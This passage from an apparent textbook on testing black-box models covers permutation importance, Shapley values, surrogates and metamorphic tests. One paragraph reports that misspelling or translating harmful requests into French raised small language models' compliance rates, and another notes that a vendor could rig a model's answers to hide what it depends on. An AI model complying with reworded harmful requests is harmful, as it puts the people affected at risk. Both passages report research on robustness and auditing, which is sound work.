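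Hooker and Mentch object to measuring an input's importance by shuffling its values, because this forces the model to extrapolate. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women, and the importance score then depends on the model's predictions for those men. Others had already noticed that permutation scores favour correlated inputs, and Hooker and Mentch explained this through extrapolation. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou later published the argument as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (2021).

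The problem can arise without a planted fault. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, so the correct ranking of the inputs was known. When all the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all gave the correct ranking. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. The linear models still gave the correct ranking.

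A simpler simulation shows the mechanism, with an outcome that is x₁ plus noise and an irrelevant input, x₂, that is strongly correlated with x₁. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same cell, or leaf, as the new case. There are hardly any training cases where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, so the leaves covering that region also contain distant cases, including some where both inputs are low. The prediction therefore changes with x₂, which makes x₂ look important. Neural networks go wrong differently, because their predictions away from the data vary widely from one training run to the next. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found by retraining.

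*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unrestricted shuffling distorts importance scores on the standard Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 inputs. A linear regression with pairwise interaction terms explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling the land zoning variable gave it an importance of about 220, although the variance of house values is only 84. With only realistic replacement values, its score fell to 0.72, and the local tax rate and highway access became the most important inputs. The neural network's ranking was more stable, but shuffling still made highway access look about four times as important as it did with realistic replacements. The random forest was affected least, as one would expect, because it averages outcomes it has seen and can't return a value outside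 their range.

### Realistic replacements and what they miss

**Conditional permutation importance** addresses this by drawing the replacement for x_j from its distribution given the case's other inputs, $p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$, so that a man's pregnancy status stays negative. It measures how much the model's accuracy depends on information that only input j contains. *xplainfi* describes relative feature importance, a family that includes both the ordinary and conditional versions. The analyst chooses which other inputs the replacement must be consistent with. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, and choosing all gives the conditional version.

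Drawing such values is harder than shuffling because the conditional distribution is unknown. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a common shortcut of predicting x_j from the other inputs by regression and shuffling only the residuals, the parts left unpredicted. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce impossible values. They instead use ranks to convert each input to a standard normal scale, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the inputs.

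Conditional scores have the drawback of being low for any input that the other inputs largely determine. In the worked example, the score for x₁ drops to 0.0017 because x₁ can be predicted almost exactly from x₂, and the score for x₂ is zero. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and consider it acceptable. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider it as concerning as extrapolation. Their example is a model that adds two inputs with equal weights, where the inputs have a strong negative correlation in the training data. The prediction then hardly varies, so a measure that divides up its variance would give both inputs an importance near zero. If someone later controls the inputs separately, the correlation disappears and both inputs strongly affect the prediction.

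Zhu and Apley propose an importance score that builds on ALE. It adds up small changes in the prediction along paths that stay near the data, then takes the variance of the resulting curves. In their tests, the score agreed with the permutation ranking when the model extrapolated well and was more reliable when the model did not. It also needs far fewer computations.

Another way to avoid extrapolation is to drop or shuffle an input, train a new model, and see how much accuracy falls. Hooker and Mentch recommend this and report that it ranks inputs much like conditional importance does. The score describes the new model, though, which makes it less useful for validating a finished one. A tester with only query access also can't calculate it.

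Models A and B show why this choice matters. In the first hospital, the sign completely determines the mark, so the only realistic replacement for a patient's mark is the same mark. Conditional importance is therefore zero for both inputs in both models. Retraining without the mark also gives zero, because the new model can use the sign. Only the unrestricted shuffle separates the two models, and it does so by creating patients who are impossible in the first hospital but common in the second.

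Extrapolation makes permutation scores a poor description of a model on its own data, but it is useful for testing how the model behaves off its training distribution. In the worked example, the model's predictions on the data never exceed 1, yet it has a partial dependence of 8, so it must return much larger values elsewhere. The ICE curves show that it does so when the readings differ by more than 0.2. ALE and conditional importance miss the fault because they avoid that region. A tester can plot both partial dependence and ALE curves and investigate where they differ. A difference does not prove that there is a fault, because the curves also differ for the harmless model x₁x₂. Partial dependence averages over all values of x₂, whereas ALE uses only those that occur with the given x₁.

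An extreme prediction matters if the inputs that produce it could occur in practice. A hospital record of a pregnant man is most likely a typing error (though a model should arguably handle those too), but two sensors will eventually disagree by 0.2.

For forests, a statistical test can indicate when permutation scores involve extrapolation. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) add an input of random numbers before training. They then shuffle each input, measure how far the shuffled cases lie from the training cases in their leaves, and compare this with the distance after shuffling the random input. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for the independent inputs was well above 0.5. The test weakens as the number of inputs grows, because distances become similar in many dimensions, so Foote and Krizanc suggest first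 combining correlated inputs into a few groups. The test also requires the trees and the training data, so it suits developers more than outside auditors.

### Variance-based indices and interactions

Engineers faced the same question about computer simulations, and their answer was to divide up the variance of the output. These **Sobol indices** come in two kinds, which Zhu and Apley give as

$$\text{main}_j = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_j]\big), \qquad \text{total}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-j})\big].$$

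The main index is the variance that input j accounts for by itself, and the total index is the average variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed. Analysts usually divide both by Var(f(X)) to get shares of the total variance. When the inputs are independent, the total index is at least as large as the main index, and the difference is the variance due to interactions, meaning effects of j that depend on the values of other inputs.

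Inputs in patient records are rarely independent, although independence is a natural assumption for a simulation, where the engineer can set each input freely. The table gives the shares for the worked example, calculated once with the data as they are and once with x₁ and x₂ drawn independently.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Main index, data as they are | 100% | 99% |
| Total index, data as they are | 1% | 0% |
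| Main index, independent inputs | 2% | 2% |
| Total index, independent inputs | 98% | 98% |

On the real data, the two readings are near-duplicates, so each by itself accounts for practically all of the variance in the predictions and leaves almost none for the other to explain. When the inputs are independent, nearly all of the variance comes from the interaction between the readings, which is the fault in the model.

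Borgonovo and colleagues connect these indices to permutation importance. If the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly, conditional importance is twice the total index. Importance from unrestricted shuffling is also twice an index of the same form, except that this index draws the replacement value independently of the other inputs. In the example, this second index is about 29, which is about 350 times the variance of the predictions on the data.

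The **H statistic**, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, measures interactions from partial dependence curves. For two inputs j and k it is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[\text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - \text{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \text{PD}_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i \text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2},$$

where PD_jk is the average prediction with both inputs fixed, and each function is first shifted to have mean zero. The question is what share of the joint effect remains after subtracting the two separate effects. A value of 0 means that the effects simply add up, and with independent inputs the value can't exceed 1. In the worked example it is 0.97 if x₁ and x₂ are independent. On the actual data it is more than 16, which makes no sense as a share. The separate curves come mostly from queries that returned 10, whereas the joint effect in the denominator comes from the data,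 where the model never returns 10.

### Shapley values

The measures so far, apart from ICE curves, describe a model over a whole population. A patient or loan applicant is more likely to ask why the model gave this particular prediction. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in a set S have the values of the case in question and the rest come from other cases. The share of input j is

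$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

To compute the Shapley value of input j, we reveal the d inputs of the case one at a time, record how much the average prediction changes when input j is revealed, and average this change over all possible orders. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, estimates these values for predictive models and is now widely used.

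For a case with both readings at 0, the model of the worked example returns 0, against an average of 0.5. If x₁ comes first, the average prediction rises from 0.5 to 8 and then falls to 0 when x₂ joins it. If x₂ comes first, it rises to 8.02 before falling to 0. The shares are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(8 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0 - 8.02) = -0.26, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(8.02 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0 - 8) = -0.24.$$

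The two shares add up to −0.5, as they should, and look reasonable, but they result from large numbers that happen to cancel. They give x₂ nearly half of the credit even though it has no influence on predictions in the data. For a case with both readings at 0.5, both shares are zero.

When a SHAP calculation uses impossible combinations of inputs, the model's extreme predictions for them don't always cancel out. For one house in the Boston data with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), Borgonovo and colleagues obtained a SHAP value of 448 for the tax rate. The regression had predicted a value of about −1000 for one of the impossible combinations. Conversely, a vendor who knows which combinations will be queried can hide the model's dependence on an input by programming it to give innocuous predictions for them.

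A conditional version of Shapley values draws the missing inputs from realistic cases only. This avoids the −1000, but it shares credit among correlated inputs even when the model ignores some of them. For a model that returns x₁ everywhere, the ordinary version at (0, 0) correctly gives −0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the conditional version gives about −0.25 for each.

### An impossibility theorem for attributions

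Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that a positive Shapley value does not reliably show that raising the input would raise the prediction, and that a value of zero does not reliably show that the input makes no difference. People draw both conclusions, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of clinical-trial eligibility rules that drew the one about zero values.

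The theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions for a case x add up to the difference between its prediction and the average over a baseline distribution μ:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients averages the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline case to x.

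Even in a model with one input, an attribution can fail to show whether increasing that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a lender's model depends only on income, scaled from 0 to 1, with a uniform baseline, and an applicant has an income of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Completeness then fixes income's attribution at 0.5 minus the model's average score. One such model could have scores that rise with income between 0.4 and 0.6, and another could have scores that fall over that range, with scores at all other incomes chosen so that both models average 0.3. Both models give income an attribution of +0.2, but a small raise would increase the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Linearity extends this example to any number of inputs.

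The general result needs two further conditions. There must be room to vary the input around x, with some baseline probability just beyond the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions with any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and a piecewise linear shape outside it, which neural networks of moderate size satisfy. Now take any two different behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and any rule that decides between them from the attribution alone. Let the rule's sensitivity be its probability of detecting one behaviour and its specificity the probability of correctly recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. Then

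$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss also achieves.

This result describes the worst case over a large class of models. It does not apply to linear models, for which all the usual attribution methods are correct, and a tester who knows more about the model may do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also checked average behaviour. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use the slope near x sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no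 method did much better than guessing on images.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a prediction changes when one input moves by up to δ, query it at n random points in that range. If the slope never exceeds L, and a change of ε or more counts as sensitivity, this test raises no false alarms and detects a sensitive model with probability at least

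$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. The team need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90% for ten inputs together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result: attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead. This seems sensible for the near-duplicate readings, because no one can tell from the data how much of the prediction belongs to each.

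### Surrogate models and a rebuilt label

A tester can fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to a black box's outputs instead of summarising the black box input by input. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a surrogate's accuracy, its agreement with the true outcomes, from its fidelity, its agreement with the black box. A surrogate can be global, describing the whole model, or local, describing the model's behaviour around one case. LIME, a popular local method, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs near that case.

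A common global surrogate is the generalised additive model, a sum of one curve per input:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}\mid x]\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k(x_k),$$

where Ŷ is the black box's prediction, g is a fixed transformation and the curves h_k come from the fit. For numerical predictions, the usual measure of fidelity is the share of their variance that the surrogate reproduces,

$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2},$$

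with $s_i$ for the surrogate's prediction in case i. Fidelity depends on the cases just as accuracy does. In the worked example, an additive surrogate fitted to the data has a fidelity of 100% and describes the model as x₁. Fitted to queries with independent readings, the best one reaches about 3%, because no sum of separate curves can express a rule about the difference between two inputs.

A surrogate can nevertheless find faults that held-out scores miss. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied models that learn from labels calculated by a formula, such as labels for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually label a patient as septic using a consensus definition that combines a suspected infection with a score for organ failure, called SOFA. The liver part of that score depends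 only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. It starts at 0 and rises by one point at each of four thresholds: 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 mg/dl.

The team trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 measurements, including bilirubin, in the records of 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. The network was 97% accurate on test data. The team then fitted additive models to its predictions, without using its weights or training data. Bilirubin alone reproduced the predictions with a fidelity of 99%. Its curve was a staircase very close to the official definition of the score, so the network had learned the rule that defines its own label. The curves for the other inputs were flat. When the team left bilirubin out of the additive models, those curves were no longer flat, but fidelity dropped to 40%.

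Test data can't reveal this fault, since the same formula produced the test labels, but removing the bilirubin information does. When Hagmann and colleagues replaced every patient's bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of patients whose true score is 0. A doctor would learn nothing from the network beyond what the blood test already shows. In a review they cite of 22 sepsis prediction studies, all but one took their labels from rules of this kind.

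The surrogate worked here partly because the rule was simple and no other column duplicated bilirubin. It could not have distinguished the sign from the mark if it had been fitted to the first hospital's records. The kidney score was harder to fit because it is the larger of two scores, one for creatinine and one for urine output, and a sum of curves can only approximate a maximum. An additive model fitted directly to those labels reached 95%, which was still enough to identify both measurements.

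For the full sepsis label, the same method found only suspected infection, with a fit of 98%, and no role for the organ-failure score. This was because only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had an organ-failure score below the cut-off, so infection alone almost determined the label in that intensive-care unit. Hagmann and colleagues suggest either excluding the defining measurements from the inputs or training the model to forecast them and applying the definition to the forecast.

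## Testing stated expectations about the model's response

A curve or an importance score describes how a model responds to its inputs, and someone must then judge whether that response makes sense. Testers can also start by writing down how the prediction should respond to a certain change, then make the change and look for violations. Model B, for example, violates the expectation that switching the printed mark should not change a patient's diagnosis.

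Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester applies a change T to a case x and checks whether the model's outputs f(x) and f(T(x)) are related as expected. Unlike an ordinary test, which compares an output with the right answer, this usually requires no known outcome for either case, so it can be used on invented patients. Four kinds of expectation cover most uses.

| Expectation | Condition | Example |
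|---|---|---|
| Invariance | $\lvert f(T(x)) - f(x)\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | Switching the printed mark should not change the diagnosis |
| Monotonicity | $f(x') \ge f(x)$ if x′ is x with a higher value of input j | More rain should not lower the forecast flow of a river |
| Smoothness | $\lvert f(x') - f(x)\rvert \le L\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$ | One more year of age should not make a patient's risk jump |
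| Response to removal | f(T(x)) differs from f(x), or the model declines to answer, if T removes the evidence | Blocking the pocket where a drug binds to a protein should change the predicted binding |

### Changes that should make no difference

*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) presents a tool that runs invariance tests on classifiers for tabular data. One test creates pairs of loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. The model fails if it approves one applicant and rejects the other. Deleting the gender column guarantees a pass, but the model may still discriminate through other columns that carry the same information. The tool therefore also computes the ratio of approval rates between groups. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a failure. This comparison can catch indirect discrimination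 and, like the first test, needs no outcome data.

Inventing the applicants is harder. Choosing values at random would produce married teenagers even if the training data contain none. Saha and colleagues estimate the distribution of each column and the associations between pairs of columns, and draw new cases from those estimates. A user can override any of these, for example by changing the ratio of men to women from 3:2 to 1:1 to imitate another region. To spread the tests out, the tool fits a decision tree to the model's outputs and divides the cases evenly among the tree's branches. Realistic cases have the same drawback as conditional importance, because a generator that imitates the training data will hardly ever set the dormant input of the separation theorem to 1.

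### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a model violating an expected direction. In a mid-1990s project, several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

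Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors expected the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide on admission would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

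No held-out score could have exposed this, because the held-out patients had received the same care. A tester with query access could easily have found it by changing the asthma input to "yes" for each patient without asthma and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but only if they had thought to test asthma. The team could have fixed this problem in the network, for instance by retraining without the asthma column, but they decided against using the network because they couldn't know what similar patterns it contained. They reasoned that pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could change its asthma weight.

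Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable additive model, with extra terms for pairs of inputs, to 14,199 patients from the project. It had an AUC of 0.857 on test data, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, and it too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Two more of its curves looked suspicious, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. This is a good argument for readable models, because a doctor looking through the curves can notice faults that nobody thought to include in a list of expectations.

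### Searching for the worst violation

An automated search can find some failures of a black box that the tester did not anticipate. The tester states a general property, such as "the score never falls as income rises", and an algorithm looks for the applicant and the change in inputs that violate it most. In *Automated Dependence Plots*, Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed such a search for numerical inputs. They also call the resulting plots diagnostic curves.

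Their curves generalise the ICE curve. Start from a case x₀ and move it in a direction v, which may change several inputs at once:

$$\tilde f_v(t) = f(x_0 + t\,v).$$

Let H be the set of all curves that satisfy the expectation. The size of the violation is the distance from the model's curve to the nearest member of H:

$$U(\tilde f_v) = \min_{h \in H} \int_a^b \big(\tilde f_v(t) - h(t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

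Suppose an applicant's score at five rising levels of income is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. The nearest curve that never falls replaces both 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.5, so the mean squared distance is (0.04 + 0.04)/5 = 0.016. For smoothness, H contains the curves whose slope stays within a limit L. If the score may change by at most 0.3 per level, only the drop of 0.4 is too steep. The nearest acceptable curve has 0.65 and 0.35 in those two places, at a distance of 0.001. (Models built from decision trees always move in jumps, so for them the useful question is how big the jumps are.)

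The search for the worst direction needs only queries:

1. Compute U for each input on its own and start with the direction that has the highest value.
2. Take every pair of inputs and rotate the current direction in the plane of that pair, through a grid of angles. Discard any direction that changes more inputs than a reader could follow, say three.
3. Compute U for each remaining direction and keep the best.
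4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rotation increases U.

The tester can run this from many starting cases and keep the worst result. The limits a and b come from the range of each input in the data. To test only realistic cases, the tester can also fit a density to the training data and stop the curve where that density gets too low. To test the model off its training distribution, the tester can leave this restriction out.

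In simulations where Inouye and colleagues knew the worst direction, the search found it in 100%, 97% and 98% of runs when at most one, two and three inputs could change, respectively. On a random forest for loans, it found a violation of 0.0016, while the largest violation among 10,000 random directions was 0.0007. These are good results, but the search is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the worst direction. It improves a direction step by step, so it could easily miss a fault that appears only when three inputs change together. A small U is therefore weak evidence that the model meets the expectation, although a large U does prove a violation.

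In the team's loan example, the search revealed a difference between models that test accuracy did not. A random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network all had a test accuracy of about 62% on German credit data. The worst curves from 100 random applicants were nearly monotonic for the two tree models but far from monotonic for the network. Ordinary partial dependence and ICE plots, selected, as usual, for the largest variance, did not show this difference.

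For images, the team varied transformations such as rotation and blur instead of single pixels. Their stop-sign detector came from a network with 97% test accuracy. Its least monotonic response was to rotation: it failed to detect the sign when the image was partly turned, but detected it again when the sign was almost upside down. The network had apparently learned to detect a white horizontal band and did not rely on the letters. Changing saturation and contrast together hardly affected the detector, which suggests that it did not use colour either. The algorithm cannot determine whether ignoring colour is a fault, because that depends on what one expects of a stop-sign detector.

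### Changes that people can actually make

Real cases often don't change along a straight line through input space. An applicant who stays two more years at the same address also gets two years older, and no applicant's level of education goes down. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester specify such facts and then estimate how often the prediction changes when the inputs change in permitted ways.

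How much a model's predictions should change depends on its use. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), which this method builds on, contrasts two cases. A lender's model should respond to applicants' actions, because otherwise it may permanently deny some of them credit. If a model detects automated accounts, however, their owners will evade it if it responds to their actions, so it should not.

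Formally, the tester describes the feasible actions a for a case x and the side effects ε that each action may have. An action leads to the reachable case x′ = x + a + ε. The responsiveness of the model at x is the probability that a reachable case gets a prediction in some target set, such as "approve":

$$\rho(x) = P\big(f(x') \in \text{target}\big).$$

The estimation is a sampling procedure:

1. Put inputs that a constraint or side effect ties together into one group, such as age and years at the address.
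2. For each group, draw a change at random and draw again if it breaks a constraint. Then add the side effects.
3. Combine the groups into one reachable case, and repeat until there are n cases.
4. Query the model on all of them. The estimate is k/n, where k is the number of cases that hit the target.

The grouping greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If one draw in ten is accepted for each of two groups, drawing them separately takes an average of 20 attempts, compared with 100 for drawing them together.

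Each query either hits the target or misses it, so the guarantees are those of repeated coin tosses. With $B_q(a,b)$ for the q-quantile of a beta distribution, the interval

$$\big[\,B_{\alpha/2}(k,\;n-k+1),\;\; B_{1-\alpha/2}(k+1,\;n-k)\,\big]$$

contains ρ(x) with probability at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence, an interval no wider than 0.1 takes 402 queries, and one no wider than 0.05 takes 1,574.

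To show that a prediction is practically fixed, the tester has to rule out that ρ(x) is at or above some small threshold τ. If it were, n queries would all miss the target with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. This must be smaller than α, so

$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\tau)},$$

which gives 29 queries for τ = 10% and 299 for τ = 1%. Cheon and colleagues checked the method on credit data where they could list every reachable case. With 30 queries per applicant and a threshold of 10%, it wrongly called a prediction fixed 0.1% of the time and detected 88% of the predictions that were.

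The guarantee covers only one person at a time, and *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) objects that checks of this kind offer no assurance about people who are not in the data. The guarantee is also based on the assumption that all feasible actions are equally likely. A rejected applicant needs only one action that works, and she may have one even if fewer than 1% of feasible actions work.

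Even so, the method finds serious faults. Cheon and colleagues describe a risk score from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission that predicted reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his record. The score was simple and public, yet outside auditors who examined it periodically had not noticed. The team trained models on data from 29,400 defendants in New York State and tested whether a clean record would change the prediction. They let the counts of earlier arrests and convictions fall to zero together, let participation in prison programmes rise, and kept demographic and sentence-related inputs fixed. For 17.3% of the defendants who the boosted-tree model predicted would be rearrested, none of these changes altered the prediction. To find out why, the team relaxed one constraint at a time, and the predictions became responsive mainly when age at release or drug abuse could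 change.

Whether a model appears open to manipulation depends heavily on the constraints used in the check. Researchers trained 901 models to detect bots in a dataset of Twitter accounts and looked for the most accurate one that bots could not easily fool. The most accurate model had an AUC of 0.763, but 60% of its bot predictions were open to manipulation. Using only inputs that an account's owner can't alter cut the AUC to 0.570. With simplified constraints, 687 models passed the check. The most accurate of these appeared completely safe, but 57.1% of its bot predictions were open to manipulation under the exact constraints. With the exact constraints, 76 models passed. The most accurate of these had an AUC of 0.727, and 9.9% of its bot predictions were open to manipulation.

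The procedure also works for testing invariance in language models. Cheon and colleagues measured how often four small open models complied with harmful requests, then reworded the requests. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest rate on the original wording, 22.7%, but misspelling the requests raised it by 31.7 percentage points and translating them into French raised it by 33. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 27.7% of the original requests, and rewording never changed its rate by more than 1.9 points. Someone choosing by the standard benchmark would have picked OLMo, even though it complied with far more of the misspelled and translated requests than Llama did.

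### Withholding the evidence

Invariance is a fault when changing an input that should determine the answer has no effect on it. This can happen with vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. If a question can be answered only from an X-ray, a model without the X-ray should decline to answer or do no better than chance.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) applied this test to 175 five-option questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had agreed required the image. With the images, GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4%. Without them, both models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it mostly refused to answer, which is the best response when the image is missing.

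*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the image with a blank placeholder in 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25%, and that of three other models by less than 10%. A small drop suggests that a model relies little on the image, but the size of the drop also depends partly on the wording of the prompt. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) did not tell models that an image was missing, because earlier work had found that accuracy falls markedly when the prompt tells them to guess without it.

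The result also depends on what replaces the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they removed the X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers on whether a finding was present. When they showed it random noise, it answered no every time. Neither result shows whether its ordinary answers depend on the X-ray, since a model may respond differently when an image is missing or meaningless.

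The team's main test therefore keeps a real X-ray in place but swaps in another patient's. In one version the new patient has the same answer to the question, and in the other the opposite answer. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would change none of its correct answers in the first version and all of them in the second. (This test does need labels, unlike most metamorphic tests, because the tester has to know which patients have the finding.)

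| System | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap (%) | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

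The difference between the last two columns measures how much the answers depend on the finding. It is 22.7 points for Qwen but only 1.4 for Mistral, with a 95% interval that includes zero, so Mistral's answers change with the image but not detectably with the finding. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. On accuracy alone, a text-only model that never sees an X-ray would rank above both Qwen and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than even Gemma, because it usually answers yes.

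The three systems that do use the image still gave about half of their originally correct answers after a swap made those answers wrong. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The audit covered no proprietary models, so it does not show how the strongest commercial systems would do.

A model's confidence may not show whether its answer is grounded in the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested how firmly a model defends its answers to the 60 Italian questions. Telling the model about a made-up consensus against it overturned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with a blank one, a gap too small to help identify ungrounded answers. The model pointed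 out the blank image in 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only four to six, so it often gave a diagnosis even after detecting that the evidence was missing.

### When the expectation is wrong

All these tests can mislead if the expectation behind them is wrong. In the pneumonia data, the readable model gave a high risk to patients with a very slow heartbeat and to those with a very fast one. A tester who had stated that risk rises with heart rate would have reported this correct behaviour as a fault. A smoothness test would also have been wrong here, because the hospitals recorded a normal heart rate as 0, and did so for 91% of patients. A step from 0 to 20 therefore goes from a healthy pulse to a nearly absent one, and the risk should jump.

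Experts can also disagree about which changes are possible. Cheon and colleagues suggest running the test under each seriously defended view. If the fault appears under all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it appears under only some, the experts have to settle their disagreement before anyone can rely on the result.

Cheon and colleagues tried this on the score that the UK introduced in 2018 to allocate donor livers. The score subtracts a patient's predicted survival without a transplant from their predicted survival with one, and has separate equations for patients with and without cancer. Nothing makes these equations consistent with each other, and other researchers had already found that predicted survival could rise when a patient got cancer, which is biologically implausible and can push cancer patients down the list. Cheon and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated patients cancer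 in three ways: by changing only the tumour inputs, by also letting blood values vary at random, and by adding likely consequences such as kidney trouble. They flagged a patient if predicted survival without a transplant rose in at least one version, which happened for 12% of patients aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60. The fault doesn't depend on these exact figures, which are doubtful because the team report a threshold of 1% with 30 queries per patient, while their own formula requires 299.

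Most clinical expectations come from experience, and Vallon and colleagues collected theirs by surveying clinicians about which inputs should push ten-year survival in only one direction. They note that a model can learn anomalies in its data, while clinicians can miss patterns that only appear in very large numbers of patients. One test is to force the model to obey the expectation and see whether its held-out accuracy falls. If accuracy stays the same, as it did for the prostate-cancer model, the data are at least compatible with the clinicians' view.

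If the score falls, the doctors may still be right. A pneumonia model that has to treat asthma as dangerous will predict too many deaths among the asthmatic patients in the records, because those patients survived. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the error to the choice of target. The records contain deaths under the care each patient received, but the admission decision required the risk of death if all patients received the same care. The unconstrained model and the doctors were each right about a different quantity. D'Amour and colleagues would call this a structural failure.

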